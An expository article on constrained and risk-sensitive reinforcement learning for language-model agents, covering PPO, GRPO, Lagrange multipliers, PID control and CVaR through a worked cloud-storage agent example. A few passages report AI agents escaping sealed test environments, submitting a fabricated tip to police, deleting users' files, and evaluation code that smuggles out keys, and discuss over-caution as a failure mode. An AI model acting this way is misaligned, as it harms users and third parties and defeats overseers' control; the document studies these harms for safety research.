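# Constrained and risk-sensitive reinforcement learning for language-model agents

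## What is trained, and what a constraint or a risk measure adds

Reinforcement learning scores a system's actions and makes the high-scoring ones more likely, usually with the goal of the highest average score. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a separate measure of harm, called the cost, and trains the system to raise its score while keeping the cost under a limit. Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning optimises the worst outcomes instead of the average. Engineers developed both kinds of method largely for control problems such as steering a robot, where costs are frequent and easy to measure. Researchers now apply them to language models, including models that act on their own over hundreds of steps. It is still unclear how much of what works in control also works for harms that are rare and hard to see.

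### From language model to agent

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose the next token, and training changes that rule. The model becomes an agent once a surrounding program gives it tools. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system "equipped with tools that allow it to take actions", such as running code or sending messages.

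In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026), the model receives a goal in plain language and a first observation, which may be text or an image. It writes some reasoning and then an action, such as a command. The environment carries out the action and returns a new observation. This cycle repeats until the task ends, and only then does the model receive a reward. One complete run, from the first prompt to the last action, is an episode (also called a trajectory or a rollout).

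The agent sees only part of its environment. In a text adventure described in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agent types "go south", reads that it now stands in front of a garden, and has to choose its next move from the history so far because the rest of the map is hidden. Such a problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) uses this sequential structure to distinguish agent training from earlier reinforcement learning for language models, which mostly scored single answers. In *ProgAgent* (2026), the state consists of the environment and the conversation, and a tool call may change the environment itself.

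In a hypothetical example, a software agent must clear storage in a cloud project. It lists disks and backups, reads labels, checks which services use what, and deletes whatever looks abandoned. At the end, a checking program awards 1 if enough space is free and the project still runs, and 0 otherwise. Training could produce either a "fast" policy, which succeeds in 90% of episodes and destroys unrecoverable data in 2%, or a "careful" policy, which succeeds in 80% and destroys such data in 0.1%. Average reward alone favours the fast policy, but most cloud project owners would at least hesitate to choose it.

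### Return, value, critic and advantage

The return is the total reward of an episode. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) writes it as

R(τ) = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + … + γ^(T−1)·r_T

where τ is the episode, r_t the reward at turn t, T the number of turns and γ (gamma) a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Discounting sits badly with long episodes: at γ = 0.99, a reward at turn 300 keeps about 5% of its face value. *AgentGym-RL* (2025) defines its tasks without a discount, with one outcome reward between 0 and 1 after the last turn.

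The value of a point in an episode is the policy's expected return from there on. The exact value is unknown, so training often includes a critic, a second model that learns to predict it. The advantage is the actual return from that point minus the critic's prediction. If the critic predicts 0.6 halfway through the storage agent's episode and the episode ends with a reward of 1, the advantage at that point is +0.4 (ignoring discounting), and training makes the choices made there more likely. If the episode had failed, the advantage would be −0.6 and training would make those choices less likely.

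*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, the best-known way of turning advantages into updates. PPO runs the current policy to collect episodes, uses a critic to compute an advantage for every step, and then raises the probability of steps with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest. Once an action's probability has moved in the rewarded direction by a set fraction, typically 20%, from its level at collection time, a clip removes the incentive to move it further. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1, the clipped update averaged 0.82. The same update without a clip or any other limit on how far the policy could move averaged −0.39, which is worse than acting at random.

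Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, does without the critic. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for training on mathematics problems. The model makes several attempts at the same prompt, and the group's average score takes the place of the critic's prediction. The advantage of attempt i is

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

and the update then clips as PPO does. A critic is typically about as large as the policy, so dropping it saves a great deal of memory and computation. It is also hard to train well when the reward lands only on the last token. The saving has its own price in samples: *DeepSeekMath* drew 64 attempts per question.

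Suppose the storage agent makes four attempts and three pass. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing attempt gets an advantage of about +0.58 and the failure gets −1.73. Every token in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage. If one of the passing attempts wiped a disk that had no backup, and the checking program did not test for that, training reinforces the deletion along with everything else in the attempt.

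The division also changes how strongly each result affects training. A lone success among 64 attempts gets an advantage of nearly 8, while a success in a group where half succeed gets 1. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes this as a bias towards questions whose answers vary little, and adds that removing the division also has a drawback, since it gives less weight to questions that the model almost always fails. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the amount of information in the estimate depends on group size and on how much the rewards differ. When all attempts score alike, every advantage is zero. Likewise, a group without a harmful attempt contains no comparison from which the model could learn to avoid one.

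Both methods usually include a KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far one model's token probabilities are from another's, here the model in training and a reference copy, normally the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The penalty discourages drift, particularly towards odd text that an imperfect scorer rates highly. PPO for language models usually subtracts it from the reward at each token, whereas GRPO puts it directly in the training objective so that it does not affect the advantages. *DeepSeekMath* gave it a weight of 0.04. Some work drops the penalty, such as *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains robot-control models and relies on clipping instead. A KL penalty is not a safety limit, because if the reference model already deletes disks without looking for a backup, staying close to it preserves that behaviour.

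### Why one reward is awkward for harm

The obvious way to discourage data loss is to subtract a penalty for it from the reward r. The agent then trains on r − λc, where c is 1 if an episode destroys data and 0 otherwise, and λ is a penalty weight chosen by hand. We assume for now that a reliable check for destroyed data exists.

With λ = 1, the fast policy scores 0.90 − 0.02 = 0.88 and the careful one 0.80 − 0.001 = 0.799, so the reckless policy still wins despite the penalty. With λ = 1,000, the fast policy scores −19.1 and the careful one −0.2, and both lose to a useless agent that never deletes anything and scores exactly 0. That agent is the extreme case of over-caution, which means refusing, escalating or stopping when acting would have been safe and wanted. The careful policy scores highest for some range of weights between these two. But a designer could reasonably think that losing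 an unrecoverable database is 1,000 times as bad as tidying one project is good, and has no obvious way to find the right range except to train, check the resulting behavior and train again.

*SafeDojo* objects to the fixed penalty for two reasons. The trade-off is sensitive to a hand-picked weight, and because the method sets no boundary, an episode with a high enough reward can still be favoured even when it exceeds the tolerable cost. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, find the same weakness in methods that steer an already trained model as it generates text. When these methods use a single score, safety limits either drop out or become manually tuned penalties.

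Choosing a penalty weight was already difficult before penalties were applied to harm. Schulman and colleagues used a KL penalty, which penalized how far each update moved from the previous policy. They found it hard to choose one weight that worked across problems, or even throughout training on one problem, because conditions change as the policy learns. One of their solutions was to set a target for the divergence, halve the weight when the measured value fell well below the target, and double it when the value rose well above. On the robot tasks, this was only slightly better than a fixed weight (0.74 against 0.72 for the best version of each), and clipping beat both. But constrained methods rely on the same idea of fixing a target and adjusting the weight to meet it.

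### Three repairs

A constraint replaces the guessed penalty weight with a stated limit on average harm. The designer sets the limit, d, and training seeks the highest reward among policies whose average harm is at most d. Formally, this is a constrained Markov decision process. The penalty weight λ becomes a Lagrange multiplier, which rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls once it complies. People can argue sensibly about a harm rate but not about λ. Limits can also guard against over-caution. *Safety as a Budget* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about images, caps the rates of harmful answers and refusals separately, each with its own multiplier. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) builds such limits into GRPO. Because these limits apply to an average, many small losses and one ruinous loss can count the same.

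Some risk-sensitive objectives replace the average over all episodes with a measure of the worst outcomes. The common choice is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean return over the worst fraction α of episodes. With α = 0.05, training targets the worst 5% of episodes, and improving an already good episode doesn't raise the objective. The designer chooses α but doesn't set a tolerable harm rate, and the objective doesn't control performance on ordinary episodes.

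A distributional critic predicts the whole distribution of possible returns or costs, whereas an ordinary critic predicts only the expected value. An ordinary critic's estimate of 0.8 could mean a near-certain modest result or a gamble that might end in disaster. A distributional critic can distinguish the two partway through an episode, before any disaster happens. It doesn't change the training objective, so the policy becomes more cautious only if training uses its predictions in a budget constraint or a tail objective. GRPO users would first have to add a critic, which would give up GRPO's main attraction of not needing one.

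All of this happens during training and changes how often a policy does harm, but it does not stop a particular command when the agent issues it. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) leaves that to runtime safeguards such as permission checks and monitors, which catch harmful commands that training did not prevent.

### How agent harm differs from a control cost

A simulated robot can incur a cost at every step it spends in a forbidden area. A single training batch then contains thousands of examples of the behavior to avoid, each tied to a specific step and most about equally bad. Harms from software agents, by contrast, are rare, hard to tie to a specific step, and uneven in severity.

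Such failures are rare. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports that Anthropic searched more than 141,000 evaluation runs for cases in which its models had reached the internet from test environments that should have been sealed, and found three incidents. Anthropic ran the search after the incidents, the earliest of which dated back to April.

Delays of this kind are common. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it landed on a site for unsolved murders in Philadelphia. It submitted a fabricated tip, posing as someone who might know about the case. Police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia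 police* (2026). A training run that scored the episode as soon as it ended would have recorded no cost.

Severity also varies widely. Anthropic had Claude rate the risk of nearly a million tool calls on a scale from 1 to 10. Automatic meeting reminders averaged 1.7, and code that smuggled out access keys averaged 6.0, though Anthropic suspects that many of the riskiest calls came from evaluations. Deletions also differ in severity. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes an accident caused by links that make one folder stand in for another. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes the loss of months of work. A cost of 0 or 1 treats the loss of a show's entire edit like the loss of an old log file. A graded cost can separate the two, but somebody has to set the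 grades, which brings back some of the guesswork that a budget was supposed to remove.

Finally, the harm may follow from one action among hundreds. Anthropic classed only 0.8% of tool calls as apparently irreversible, and its example, an email to a customer, is usually harmless. In an episode with 300 calls, the agent may spend 299 listing, reading and checking. Basic GRPO would give all 300 the same advantage, so it would discourage the sensible inventory at the start as much as the harmful deletion. Scoring each step helps in mathematics, where the step-scored version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* beat the version that scored only outcomes, but it requires a scorer that can recognise a bad step when it happens, which is hard for agents. Qi and colleagues warn that small early errors compound over long episodes and that the resulting harm can be delayed and hard to attribute. The storage agent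 might misread a label at call 12 and delete the disk at call 240, with every step in between reasonable given the mistake.

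## Theory: limiting average harm with a Lagrange multiplier

The constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP for short, has a compact form. Write J_R for the average return of a policy and J_C for its average cost. With a single cost and a budget d, the problem is to

maximise J_R subject to J_C ≤ d

For the storage agent, J_R is the share of episodes that pass the final check and J_C is the share that destroy unrecoverable data. Both are averages over all the episodes the policy might produce, so d limits the rate of destructive episodes but does not constrain any single episode.

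### From a limit to a price

Reinforcement learning maximises one number, and a CMDP has two. The usual way round this is the Lagrangian

L(π, λ) = J_R − λ(J_C − d)

where π is the policy and the multiplier λ is zero or more. Suppose that λ always takes the value that makes L smallest. For a policy within its budget, that value is λ = 0, and L equals J_R. For a policy over its budget, L falls without limit as λ grows. The policy with the highest L under this worst-case λ is therefore the solution to the constrained problem.

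For a fixed λ, the term λd is a constant. What remains is ordinary reinforcement learning on r − λc, exactly like training with a hand-picked penalty. Constrained training differs only in how λ gets its value. It alternates a policy step, which trains on r − λc while λ stays fixed, with a dual update:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

Here J_C is the harm rate in recent episodes and η is a step size. The maximum with zero keeps λ from becoming negative, which would reward harm.

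Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, analyse a version that finishes training the policy before each dual update. That often takes too much computation, so the common version follows each small policy update with a small dual update. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, train separate critics for reward and cost, because λ can change quickly and a critic of the combined score would become outdated. They also divide the whole update by 1 + λ so that a large multiplier doesn't cause destabilisingly large steps.

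### The storage agent with a budget of 0.5%

As before, the fast policy succeeds in 90% of episodes and destroys data in 2%, and the careful one succeeds in 80% and destroys data in 0.1%. Suppose the agent uses the fast policy in a fraction p of episodes and the careful one in the rest. Its harm rate is 0.001 + 0.019p, which reaches the budget of 0.005 at p = 4/19, or 21%. Its success rate is then 0.80 + 0.10 × 4/19 = 0.821.

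The Lagrangian gives the same answer. The fast policy scores 0.90 − 0.015λ and the careful one 0.80 + 0.004λ. The two lines cross at

λ* = 0.1 / 0.019 = 5.26

where both policies score 0.821. At any other λ, one of them scores more. So 0.821 is the lowest ceiling that any multiplier can put on the success rate, and the mixture reaches it.

The multiplier λ* measures how many extra successes the agent gains for each extra harm the budget allows. Moving 1,000 episodes from the careful to the fast policy gains 100 successes and loses data in 19 more episodes, which is 5.26 successes per loss. Loosening the budget from 0.5% to 0.6% would therefore raise the success rate by about half a percentage point. Chittepu and colleagues call λ* a "shadow price" for harm, and it is a useful check on the budget. A λ* of 5.26 should alarm a designer who thinks a lost database is 1,000 times as bad as a tidy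 project is good. The careful policy has the best penalised score only for weights between 5.26 and 800, so at that designer's weight of 1,000 neither policy is worth running. λ* also depends on the units of reward. Stooke and colleagues note that multiplying all rewards by ten multiplies λ* by ten, although the best policy and the budget stay the same.

The best solution picks a policy at random for each episode. If the agent had to use the same policy every time, only the careful one would fit the budget, and success would drop to 0.80. Such randomness is typical of constrained problems. *The Multi-Armed Bandit, with Constraints* (2012) cites a result by Feinberg and Rothblum that, for a broad class of problems with W constraints, some optimal solution makes one random choice at the start among W + 1 deterministic policies, each differing from the next in a single state. With one budget,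 the choice is between two policies, which might differ only in whether the agent looks for a backup before it deletes.

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, points out that randomising decisions that can cause harm makes a system hard to explain and to hold accountable. However, the best deterministic policy can be far worse than the best randomised one, and even checking whether any deterministic policy satisfies the constraints is NP-hard.

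A fixed penalty of 5.26 doesn't produce the 21% mixture, because every mixture scores the same at that weight. Even the fast policy alone, at four times the budget, scores as well as the others. The fast policy scores best at a slightly lower penalty, and the careful policy scores best at a slightly higher one. The blog post compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Every strategy has the same expected winnings against an opponent who plays at random, but only random play is safe if the opponent can change strategy. Similarly, the 21% mixture is the only one that keeps λ from changing.

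*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that such problems arise in ordinary tasks. In its example, an agent moves between a base and two regions. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much as possible at the base. Choosing between the available moves with a coin flip solves the task, but no fixed weights on the regions do. With both weights below 1, the agent spends half its time at the base, which leaves too little for the two regions. If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays in that region permanently. With both weights equal to 1, all policies score the same.

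The KL penalty that language-model training usually includes changes this. Chittepu and colleagues show that, with the penalty, each λ has a single best policy and average harm never rises as λ rises. Suppose the reference model chooses the fast way of working half the time, and the KL penalty applies to that choice with a weight of 0.04. Then at λ = 5.26 the policy still chooses the fast way half the time, with harm at 1.05%, while at λ = 8.05 it does so 21% of the time and meets the budget. A binary search can therefore find a fixed multiplier that keeps harm at the target rate.

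### When the multiplier method finds the best policy

In the constrained problem, we choose a policy first and then the worst λ for it, while in the dual problem we choose λ first and then the best policy for it. Strong duality means that both orders give the same value, as they did for the storage agent. In *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, Altman wrote such problems as linear programs and showed that the two values are equal under suitable conditions. Paternain and colleagues proved that they are equal for a general class of policies if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy is strictly feasible, meaning strictly below the budget. An agent that can decline a task usually has such a policy, provided that doing nothing is harmless.

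The proof relies on mixing policies. For the storage agent, the curve of best achievable success rate against budget rises steeply from 0 to 0.80 as the budget goes from zero to 0.1%, climbs slowly to 0.90 at 2%, and then stays flat. Mixing two policies reaches any point on the straight line between them, so the curve is concave, meaning it never falls below a line joining two of its points. The multiplier is the slope of a line that touches the curve from above, and a concave curve has such a line at every budget. Over-caution appears in the steep first stretch. With a budget of 0.05%, the agent would work carefully in half its episodes and decline the other half, and the multiplier would be 800.

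A neural network can't represent every policy, so a gap returns. Paternain and colleagues bound it by

(B₀ + λB) × ε / (1 − γ)

where B₀ and B are limits on the size of the per-step reward and cost, ε is the network's worst-case error in action probabilities, and γ is the discount factor. They conclude that an expressive network pays almost nothing, because the bound shrinks in proportion to ε. For rare harms the bound is much less reassuring. Its λ is the multiplier of a problem with a tighter budget, and at γ = 0.99 and B = 1 the tightening is 100ε. An error of just 0.005 percentage points uses up the entire 0.5% budget, and beyond that the bound becomes infinite. The true gap could be far smaller, but this theorem can't establish that.

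The paper also cautions that most network policies in the literature output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution. This matters less for language models, which assign a probability to every possible next token. The more relevant condition is that the policy step must come close to the best policy for the current λ. In the paper's test, an agent crosses a small grid by a safe or an unsafe bridge and must avoid the unsafe one with 99% probability. The gap effectively vanished when the policy step was exact. It closed more slowly when each policy step was one small update, and coarser policies left larger gaps.

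Uncertainty about the environment can also make the duality gap positive. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the environment's dynamics can vary within a range, and the gap is positive unless that range is a single point. An agent that must meet its budget both in a test project and in unfamiliar real ones faces this kind of problem.

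### Oscillation and PID control

Suppose training on the storage example finds the best policy for the current λ in every round, with η = 100. Starting from zero, λ rises by 1.5 in each round of the fast policy and reaches 6.0 after four. At that value the careful policy scores higher, so λ falls by 0.4 per round until it drops below 5.26 and training switches back to the fast policy. The pattern repeats every 19 rounds, 4 fast and 15 careful. Harm averages exactly 0.5% over the whole cycle, although no single round has that rate.

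Real policies change gradually, which makes the swings worse. λ keeps growing while harm is above the limit, so it peaks only when harm has fallen back to the limit. By then λ is too high and pushes harm and reward lower than necessary. In a small run by Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, λ passed its switching point after about 382,000 rollouts, but the policy didn't switch until about 390,000, and λ kept growing in the meantime.

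Stooke and colleagues recognised this as a familiar problem in control engineering. The dual update adds up past errors, which engineers call integral control, and a badly tuned integral controller swings in just this way, with the control a quarter of a cycle behind the error. Their remedy is a PID controller, which adds a proportional and a derivative term:

λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·∂)

Δ is the current excess over the budget, J_C − d. I is the running sum of past excesses, never below zero. ∂ is the rise in cost since the last iteration, or zero if cost fell. The three K values set the strength of each term, and setting K_P = K_D = 0 gives the ordinary update. With K_P = 100, a jump in the storage agent's harm rate to 2% would immediately add 1.5 to λ, and the addition would disappear once the rate returned to 0.5%. The derivative term reacts to rising cost before the cost reaches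 the limit.

On simulated robots, a larger K_I alone also removed the oscillations, but it made λ swing between extremes from one iteration to the next and lowered the reward. Adding the proportional term damped the swings and kept rewards high across a wide range of K_I. In one test, the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot. But the method needs a usable cost estimate at every iteration, and that estimate is very noisy when harms are rare.

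### Averaged policies and the final policy

Many convergence proofs cover the average of all the policies produced during training, but developers normally deploy the last one. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains that deploying the average means storing every policy and drawing one at random, and that the policy drawn may badly violate the constraint. In the 19-round cycle, 4 of the 19 stored policies would destroy data at four times the budgeted rate. Averaging the network weights doesn't help, because the resulting network generally doesn't implement the average of the policies.

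Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose continuing the dual update indefinitely. They train a policy that takes λ as an additional input, so it learns the best behaviour for each value of λ. After deployment, λ continues to rise and fall with the measured harm, and the policy changes its behaviour accordingly. They prove that the long-run average harm then meets the constraints with probability one and that the reward stays close to optimal. For a software agent, someone would have to measure harm promptly during deployment. If reports took two months to arrive, as with the false murder tip, λ would be responding to behaviour from two months earlier.

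A guarantee for the final policy is known as last-iterate convergence. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) is an earlier example. Lu and colleagues say that such methods add regularisation to both the policy and the multiplier, and are either hard to implement or limited to simplified settings. Their own method adds a quadratic penalty to the Lagrangian, with strength β. In the storage example, one more unit of harm then costs

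λ + β(J_C − d)

instead of a flat λ. At λ = 5.26, harm costs more than the fast policy gains whenever the rate is above 0.5%, and less whenever it is below. The 21% mixture becomes the only optimum, and training can settle there. Stooke and colleagues had already noted that a quadratic penalty damps oscillation much as their proportional term does.

Lu and colleagues prove that their method converges for policies stored as tables and for a simple log-linear class. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, though the method performed about as well as established ones when they tested it with neural networks on simulated robots. The proof guarantees a result within ε of the best reward and of the limit after on the order of 1/ε⁶ gradient evaluations. For a budget of 0.5%, a reasonable error would be 0.1 percentage points, or ε = 0.001, which gives on the order of 10¹⁸ evaluations. This is an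 upper bound, and the method may need far fewer in practice, but the theory gives little assurance for budgets that small.

### What each kind of constraint promises

So far the budget has applied to the average cost. Other constraints give different guarantees, and the table compares them for a million users who run one episode each. The level h is the largest tolerable cost of one episode, and δ is a small probability.

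| Constraint | Condition | One user | A million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | Average cost is at most d | No limit on this episode, and the risk may exceed d for some kinds of task | Total cost of about d × 1,000,000 at most, spread in any way |
| Chance constraint | The probability that cost exceeds h is at most δ | A small chance of a loss above h, which could be of any size | About δ × 1,000,000 losses above h at most |
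| Per episode | Cost is at most h in every episode | No loss above h | No loss above h for anyone, but up to h each |
| Per state | Expected remaining cost is at most d from every point | A risk within d for this task, at every stage | The same total as for expected cost, and no kind of task exceeds d |

If cost is 1 when data is destroyed and 0 otherwise, the average cost equals the probability of harm, and the first two rows coincide. They differ when cost varies with the amount of harm. An average budget of five lost files per episode allows losing five files every time, or losing 48,000 files once in every 9,600 episodes. A chance constraint can make losses of more than 100 files rare, but it counts a loss of 101 files the same as a loss of 48,000. Constraints on the average of the worst episodes, covered in a later section, do account for the size of the loss. If cost can be negative,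 very safe episodes can also cancel harmful ones.

A limit on average harm can also leave some users with much more risk than others. Suppose 90% of storage projects have full backups, and every loss happens in the other 10%. An average limit of 0.5% then allows a 5% loss rate for owners without backups. If the share of such projects doubles after deployment, the overall rate doubles to 1% even if the policy stays the same. In the small CMDP that the 2023 last-iterate paper examines, the best policy depends on how often episodes start in each state. Chittepu and colleagues warn that their calibration of λ may be sensitive to this kind of mismatch between calibration prompts and real use. A per-state limit of 0.5% would protect owners without backups, but in some states no action may be safe enough, and the agent sees only part of the state.

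*On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) reports that a budget on expected harm can also produce a unique optimal policy that violates Bellman's principle, the principle that the rest of an optimal plan is optimal from whatever state the agent has reached. The agent may take a risk in one situation because its policy avoids harm in another, even if that other situation never arose in this episode. Constraints on each individual run, called sample-path constraints, avoid this.

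Stronger guarantees are harder to train for. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, 2019) aims to keep an agent in a safe set with high probability throughout its operation. Reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to optimise for that, so the method relaxes the constraint. One simple substitute limits the sum of the risks at each step, which is never less than the chance of at least one failure. Over 300 steps, a 0.5% limit allows an average risk of about 0.0017% per step. The sum also counts 100 steps in an unsafe state as 100 failures.

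*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) starts with the strict requirement that every possible response be safe. Du, Kong and Srikant call this hard to solve with neural networks and, like much earlier work, relax it to a limit on the expected cost. A language model normally gives every token some probability, however small, so ruling out a harmful response entirely requires something that blocks the response or the action.

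### The case for a budget, and the objection to it

A harm rate is easier to debate than a value of λ. Paternain and colleagues add that constraints and weights produce the same trade-offs, but that a constraint is often considerably simpler to specify. Once the agent is within its harm budget, training also stops pushing it towards refusing safe work.

Critics can object to that relief because, if harm earns reward, training will use the whole budget. The storage agent could stay at 0.1% harm, but with a budget of 0.5% it causes about 4,000 more data losses per million episodes in exchange for about 21,000 more successes. Worse, when the constraint is slack and λ reaches zero, training does not favor a policy with 0.1% harm over one with 0.4% harm and the same success rate.

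Part of the objection also applies to penalties. A fixed weight of 5 permits a harm rate of 2%, but the designer never has to write that rate down. A budget at least makes the rate explicit, and λ* measures what the agent gains by using it. The designer can also lower d, or aim below it. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) builds a margin into the constraint. "Zero violation" here means that average harm stays within the limit, so harm up to the limit can still occur.

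The free reduction in harm needs a different fix, which is to keep a constant penalty in the reward alongside the budget. With a penalty of 10 per loss, the careful policy scores 0.79 and the fast one 0.70, so training would choose the careful policy even though the budget allows more harm. The designer has to guess a weight again, but a bad guess matters less because the budget still caps the harm.

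Limiting average harm doesn't help with losses that no owner would accept, however rare. Setting d = 0 rules out even the careful policy, which destroys data once in 1,000 episodes, and leaves only the agent that never deletes anything. A permission check that refuses to delete a disk without a backup would serve those owners better, because the agent could still clear everything else.

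## Theory: objectives that weigh the worst outcomes

An objective that weighs the worst outcomes can rank policies differently than average reward does. Suppose the storage agent's return Z for an episode is 1 for a success, 0 for an ordinary failure and −5 for destroying data.

| Policy | Success | Ordinary failure | Data loss | Average return | CVaR at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 90% | 8% | 2% | 0.80 | −2.0 |
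| Careful | 80% | 19.9% | 0.1% | 0.795 | −0.1 |
| Careful, improved | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.895 | −0.1 |
| Never deletes | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The fast policy has a slightly higher average return than the original careful one, but a much lower CVaR, the average return over the worst 5% of episodes.

### Value at risk and CVaR

Value at risk (VaR) is the α-quantile of the return, meaning the lowest value z for which at least a fraction α of episodes return z or less. At α = 0.05 it is 0 for both the fast and the careful policy, because fewer than 5% of episodes end in data loss and more than 5% end in a failure of some kind. VaR is therefore 0 whether the data-loss rate is 2% or 0.1%, and it would stay at 0 if each data loss lowered the return ten times as much. A limit on VaR is a chance constraint (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015, *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with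 Percentile Risk Criteria*).

CVaR responds to the size of the losses. The worst 5% of the careful policy's episodes consist of data losses (0.1% of all episodes) and ordinary failures (4.9%), so their average is (0.001 × −5) / 0.05 = −0.1. The same calculation for the fast policy gives (0.02 × −5) / 0.05 = −2.0.

Many papers define CVaR as the average of all returns at or below VaR. That works for continuous returns, but here it would average over every failed episode and give −1.0 for the fast policy. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, note that discrete outcomes need a different form, which Rockafellar and Uryasev introduced:

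CVaR_α(Z) = max over η of { η − (1/α) · E[(η − Z)₊] }

Here (x)₊ is x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, and η is a trial threshold. Raising η by a small amount adds that amount to the first term and subtracts 1/α = 20 times that amount, multiplied by the share of episodes below η, through the second. The total therefore increases until 5% of episodes lie below η, so the best η is VaR. For the fast policy, η = 0 gives 0 − 20 × 0.02 × 5 = −2.0, while η = 1 gives −3 and η = −5 gives −5.

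For a fixed η, the expression is an ordinary average over episodes, so standard reinforcement learning can maximise it. Training must also find the right η. For example, *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to predict η for each prompt.

For a cost C, where high values are bad, CVaR is the minimum over ν of ν + (1/α) · E[(C − ν)₊]. Chow and colleagues use this formula to optimise average performance subject to a limit on the CVaR of the cost, which they enforce with a Lagrange multiplier.

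### The gradient from sampled episodes

Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived a way to raise CVaR by trial and error. The current policy runs N episodes, and the αN-th lowest return serves as an estimate v of VaR. The update direction is

(1/αN) · Σ (R_i − v) · ∇ log π(episode i)

summed only over episodes whose return R_i is at most v. The last factor is the change in the network's weights that makes episode i more likely. Because R_i − v is never positive, the update only pushes bad episodes down, and it pushes hardest on the worst. Good episodes become more likely only because probabilities have to sum to one.

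Subtracting any constant from the return doesn't bias an ordinary policy gradient, but in the CVaR gradient that constant has to be VaR. Tamar and colleagues show that applying the standard method to only the worst episodes doesn't converge to the right gradient, and that its error can be arbitrarily large. Their own estimate is also biased, but the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of sampled episodes.

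The noise is harder to deal with. With 400 episodes and α = 0.05, only 20 episodes can contribute. For the careful storage agent, those 20 are usually all ordinary failures with R_i = v = 0, which contribute nothing. Only a data loss changes the policy, and only about a third of batches this size contain one.

The usual remedy is importance sampling, which makes bad outcomes more common in the sample and then gives them less weight to correct for it. Prashanth (2018), in *Policy Gradients for CVaR-Constrained MDPs*, explains that a standard version requires knowing how the environment responds to actions, and substitutes a heuristic that uses only the policy's own action probabilities. The method finds only a locally optimal policy, because finding the global optimum is intractable even for the simpler problem of limiting variance.

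### Blindness to success

Suppose engineers raise the careful policy's success rate from 80% to 90% without changing its loss rate. The average return rises by 0.1, but CVaR stays at −0.1 because the worst 5% of episodes still consist of the same data losses plus ordinary failures. CVaR starts to rise only once the success rate passes 95%. The agent that never deletes anything has a CVaR of 0, higher than any other policy in the table, so training on CVaR alone would produce this useless agent.

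Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, call the resulting training problem "blindness to success". The optimiser sees only the worst episodes, so it can miss a good strategy that the agent is already using in many of the others. The problem becomes severe when more than a fraction α of episodes tie for the lowest return. Every R_i − v is then zero, the gradient vanishes and learning stops. Greenberg and colleagues prove that the chance of escaping within n updates is at most

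n · exp(−2N(β − α)²)

where β is the share of episodes in the tie. For an agent that never loses data and fails 20% of its tasks, with batches of 400, that is at most about 1 in 65 million per update. Larger batches make escape less likely, since they measure the flat tail more accurately.

One example is a maze with a short and a long path to a target worth 16 points. The agent loses one point per step, up to 32. In 20% of episodes, a guard on the short path also takes an average of 32 points. The short path has the higher average return, but the long path has the higher CVaR at α = 0.05. The standard method learns only from the worst 5% of episodes in each batch. The agent took the long path in up to half the episodes of a batch, but those episodes were never among the worst 5%. In most training steps, the worst 5% all scored −32 without reaching the guard or the target, so the gradient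 was zero.

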